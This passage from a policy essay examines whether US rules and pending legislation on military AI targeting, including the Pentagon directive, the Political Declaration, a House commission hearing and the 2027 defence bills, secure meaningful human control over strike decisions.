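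The directive's scope is another problem. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, whereas Maven recommends targets to people who then order strikes with other equipment. Whether the directive covers such software depends partly on where one draws the boundary of a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them.

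Reports have also differed on whether the human-judgement requirement still stands. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) said the Pentagon's January AI memorandum had "apparently removed" it. The Arms Control Association treated the requirement as established policy in its July/August issue, so the earlier report was probably mistaken. In May, Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, and predicted that such policies would change more often. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a revised version by December 2026.

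Under provision G of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what a system can and can't do, make judgements that suit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but China and Russia had not.

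This provision comes closest to ensuring knowledge of how a tool fails, but it names only automation bias, and the Vincennes crew's mistake was closer to the opposite. Training that only warns about over-reliance could raise *f* as well as *h*. There is also little proof of what such training achieves. West Point cadets made fewer automation-bias errors than civilians, but the study could not show that their education was the reason.

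### The approval button and the bills in Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws, took evidence on military AI. Witnesses argued that human approval may not amount to control, because the person who presses the button may lack the information or time to assess a recommendation, or the ability to challenge it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Information, time and the ability to challenge are three of the five conditions above.

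The hearing notice in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None appeared for the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test their account against that of the people who run targeting. Even so, it is hard to dispute their central point that approval records can show that a person agreed, but not whether that person could reasonably have disagreed.

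The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the human-judgement requirement into law and make it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow human supervision and manual control, and give operators adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene or stop the system. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

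These provisions would strengthen the authority to refuse and the knowledge of how tools fail. They would do less to provide independent information, because monitoring data and targeting logic come from the system the operator is supposed to judge. A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, addresses this gap. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

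That is a good principle, but a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. An old database entry typed in by a person would count as a non-AI source, and at Minab it would have confirmed the mistake. A recent photograph analysed by other software might be far more useful, but it might not qualify. A better rule would require evidence from different sensors or records that was recent enough to show a change at the site.

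It is also unclear whether any of this will become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had not taken up its own version after a procedural vote failed. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, but the bills would expire if Congress did not finish it by 3 January 2027. Democrats, whose senators wrote much of the Senate language, will then control both chambers, so the provisions could return even if these bills expire.

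These rules do least to secure one condition, protection for an officer who waits. The Senate draft emphasises "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, which could make commanders more careful before firing. It could also make them reluctant to reject a machine's recommendation if they expect an investigation to compare their judgement with the software's. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Civil aviation offers a model for such a record, because American pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system can avoid some penalties. A targeting officer who delayed a strike for a stated reason could receive similar protection, even if the target turned out to be genuine.
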